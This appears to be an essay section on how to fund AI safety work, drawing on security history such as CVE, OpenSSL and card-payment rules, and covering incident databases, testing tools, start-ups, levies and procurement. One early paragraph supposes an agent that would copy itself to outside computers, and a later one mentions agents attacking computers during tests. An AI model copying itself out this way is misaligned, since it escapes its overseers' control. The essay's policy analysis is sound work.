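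The most important difference is that customers already want some of what alignment research provides. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file once in every 1,000 jobs, a customer that runs 10,000 jobs a week loses about ten files a week and complains, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault. Cryptography had less of this support because a weak cipher usually works well for its users until someone breaks it.

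Suppose an agent would copy itself to outside computers if it had a clear chance, but never gets one in its ordinary work. Customers see nothing wrong, so the developer loses no sales. The developer may still look for the fault, because its staff care about safety or because it fears a future disaster. But commercial pressure will push its research towards faults that show up in everyday use. Grants do the most good when they pay for work on faults that customers won't notice.

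### Incident databases and the CVE problem

The AI Incident Database, which anyone can read for free, has collected more than 5,000 reports of harm from AI since 2018. It had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, according to *Funding the AIID*, a post on the database's blog (McGregor, 2026). That November, users transferred enough data to download the whole database almost 80,000 times, and in December its hosting costs jumped.

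Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) once recommended $100,000 to maintain the database, and the Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* describes a partnership to develop it. But McGregor thinks philanthropy is poorly suited to maintenance. He wants companies that sell governance and compliance services to sponsor the database, starting with a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible.

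As with CVE, a sponsor would help competitors that paid nothing. McGregor therefore offers sponsors extra benefits, including early access to data and direct input into how the database develops.

Selling sponsors early access seems fairly safe, because they would see the same records, only sooner. Letting them give input is riskier. Leiserson and colleagues feared that software makers who paid for CVE might play down their own flaws. A compliance company might instead prefer a database full of alarming incidents, because alarmed customers buy more compliance services. Sponsors wouldn't necessarily distort the records, but the database would need rules to stop them from influencing individual entries.

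Companies have paid Google to reach the database's readers. McGregor reports that a Google search for the database's address returned a first page full of their advertisements, and he invites them to sponsor the database instead.

The AI database lacks some of CVE's advantages. Commercial scanners depend on CVE numbers, but a governance platform can list a bank's AI systems without looking up past incidents. The database also competes with other free resources, including an incident catalogue that MIT developed with it. Many software makers write CVE records themselves, whereas AI developers have little reason to report embarrassing incidents to a public database.

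On the other hand, this would be cheap to fix. Open Philanthropy's grant was about $100,000, or 1/400 of the CVE award of about $40 million. A government that already collects incident reports from developers could pay for a public version of them, though it would have to decide how much to reveal.

### Open testing tools and OpenSSL

Free tools let any company test a model against known attacks without writing its own software. The UK AI Security Institute gives away one called Inspect. Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026, built its business around an open-source tool.

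OpenSSL's recovery suggests that the maintainers of such tools could fund their work by selling support contracts. A company that runs thousands of tests a day has good reason to want someone it can call when the tests stop working.

A single large developer could also cover the full cost, as Google does with Project Zero. OpenAI benefits from better testing even if its competitors use the same tool. But those competitors may not want to depend on software that OpenAI controls. If the code is open source, they can copy it and maintain their own versions, which would keep the tool available but leave several companies paying for nearly the same work.

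The comparison with OpenSSL fits the software that runs the tests better than the tests themselves. An encryption library still works when its code is public, but a list of attacks becomes less useful once published, because a developer can train a model to resist those attacks while leaving it vulnerable to similar ones. Alice keeps its collection of real attacks and harmful material private, which gives it something to sell. Companies will probably get software for basic tests for free but have to pay for the newest attacks, so small companies may get only the older ones.

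### Where the comparison with security breaks down

Computer security has millions of buyers, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. This could make it easier to fund safety work that benefits all of them. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of four AI developers $250 million in expected losses. Any of them would gain by paying for the whole project, though each would prefer that a competitor pay for it.

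Now suppose the project would save the developers only $200 million but save the public $20 billion. Each developer would save $50 million, so none would pay the $100 million cost alone, even though the public would save 200 times that cost. A small industry makes it easier for developers to share costs, but it gives them no extra reason to count the benefit to everyone else.

Having few buyers also makes it harder for testers to stay independent. A scanning company loses little income when one customer leaves, but Irregular might lose a large part of its income if one leading developer left, so it has a reason to keep its clients happy. A developer can also buy the tester, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo.

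Liability is less effective at deterring the worst possible harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A $1 trillion disaster would ruin a developer worth $1 trillion, and so would a $10 trillion one, so liability gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Ordinary companies rarely face this problem with data breaches, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from breach laws to AI catastrophes.

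Criminals also constantly create demand for security products, since every public ransomware attack reminds other firms why they need protection. An AI catastrophe might have no earlier examples to learn from. The incidents of summer 2026 were useful warnings, but developers mainly learned from them about agents attacking computers during tests. They may be able to infer little from those incidents about how a much more capable model would behave.

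Finally, AI may change faster than people can write standards. The payment card rules took about 17 years to go from offering an automated tool as one option to requiring one, and the post-quantum competition took almost eight to produce its first standards. METR's website used to list finding new ways to break into computers among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but METR has removed it because AI can do it now.

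A detailed rule about AI tests could force companies to keep buying a product long after it stopped being useful. Some requirements should last longer, because test machines will need proper isolation whatever the next model can do, and investigators will need records of what an agent did.

Developers will probably fund more alignment research than the history of cryptography suggests, because some of it improves their products. But the size of the worst harms and the lack of repeated losses make them less likely to fund enough of the rest.

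### Whether start-ups can do the work

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue in an essay for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, that more people in the field should start companies. They concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but they see revenue as a test of whether work is useful. A researcher can spend years persuading donors that a project matters without finding out whether anyone would use it, while a company that sells monitoring software learns quickly whether the software catches the failures that worry its customers.

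They also argue that most AI runs outside the companies that develop it. They compare this with a card payment, which passes through several firms that can each try to stop fraud. Relying only on the bank would waste the other firms' chances to stop it. Likewise, a start-up whose software sits between a hospital and an AI model can see failures that the developer never hears about, and can stop some of them.

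Money is another attraction. Mawby and Landes cite an estimate of about $190 billion in venture capital for AI in 2025, roughly 100 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Most of that $190 billion went to companies with no particular interest in safety, but even a small share would be a lot for this field. (Mawby is starting an AI safety company himself, so he has an interest in this argument.)

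The main objection is that customers pay for work whose benefits they notice. Harriet Farlow found customers for privacy and compliance advice, but not for warnings about highly capable AI. A start-up that must make payroll will move towards whatever sells. Mawby and Landes accept that many will do this, but reply that the change can be healthy if the original idea was bad.

A failed sale is good evidence against a product only when the buyer would have received most of the benefit. If hospitals try a filter and refuse to buy it, it probably doesn't help them enough. But an incident database may have no paying customers simply because everyone can read it for free. Mawby and Landes themselves say that plenty of valuable work currently has no business customers.

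Irregular offers some support for both sides. Its tests are close to AI safety work, and it turned free help into a profitable business within about two years. But its founders hope to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike, which make most of their money by protecting ordinary companies. If they succeed, work for a handful of AI developers may become a small part of Irregular's business.

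Donors have begun to invest in companies as well as make grants. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates its shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it supports. An investor like this can be more patient than a venture fund, but the company will still need customers or more donations when the money runs out.

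### Ways to create a buyer

Mawby and Landes point out that a law can require companies to buy protection only if somebody sells it. Web application firewalls, for example, were already on sale when the payment card rules began to require an automated tool. If companies such as Irregular can show that outside testing works, lawmakers could require leading AI developers to pay for it.

A **mandate** of this kind would suit dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and audits, since an inspector can check whether they happened. Under the card rules, merchants chose their own scanning companies and could get a certificate despite serious flaws. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the tester and billing the developer, or by doing the testing itself, as the US government did under the Orange Book.

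Alignment research is much harder to mandate. A law can require a developer to spend $100 million on it, but the developer could relabel work it was already doing to improve its products.

A compulsory levy on developers, distributed by an independent body, would be a better way to fund this research, as well as incident databases and free testing tools. At 0.1 percent of sales, a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would pay $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Computer security has no close precedent for such a levy. Nobody has made the security industry pay for CVE, for instance. The nearest example is the fee that the US government charged nuclear operators.

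Developers would oppose a levy, and governments might spend it badly. But a levy would not depend on any company's goodwill, and companies could not put off paying until their competitors did. It would also keep sponsors from choosing only the projects that helped them. Manifund reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, offers $5 million for safety research but excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. Mercor can reasonably set that rule for its own money, but it would be a poor rule for a public fund.

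**Procurement rules** let governments use their buying power. A government could refuse to buy a model unless independent testers had examined it and published their results. The developer would then have a commercial reason to pay for tests that mostly protect other people, just as suppliers buy SOC 2 reports to win contracts.

Security requirements for government purchases have a mixed record. FIPS certification brought OpenSSL paying customers but, in Marquess's view, did little to improve its code, and the Pentagon's own buyers kept waiving the Orange Book's requirements. Government buyers would be just as tempted to waive an AI rule whenever the best new model had not yet passed the required tests.

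A **pooled industry fund** needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set one up for AI safety in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The fund had distributed most of the money by late 2025 and announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund thinks it is winding down. In 2025 FAR.AI, a single safety research non-profit, secured commitments of about three times the fund's initial amount, mostly from other sources, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

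The Forum's fund resembles the money that companies pledged after Heartbleed, which helped for a few years but did not become regular income. Akrites, the open-source coalition, may do better because its members have to contribute. AI developers could adopt the same rule, with each paying according to its sales. They would still need a reason to join, and a government could give them one by counting membership toward a legal duty.

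Donors are also trying to fund cooperation between developers directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI developers help check each other's security before releasing models. RSA Data Security similarly used prizes to get evidence about its encryption. Outsiders could enter RSA's contest with a computer and some mathematics, but the new prize requires competitors to let each other inspect their security.
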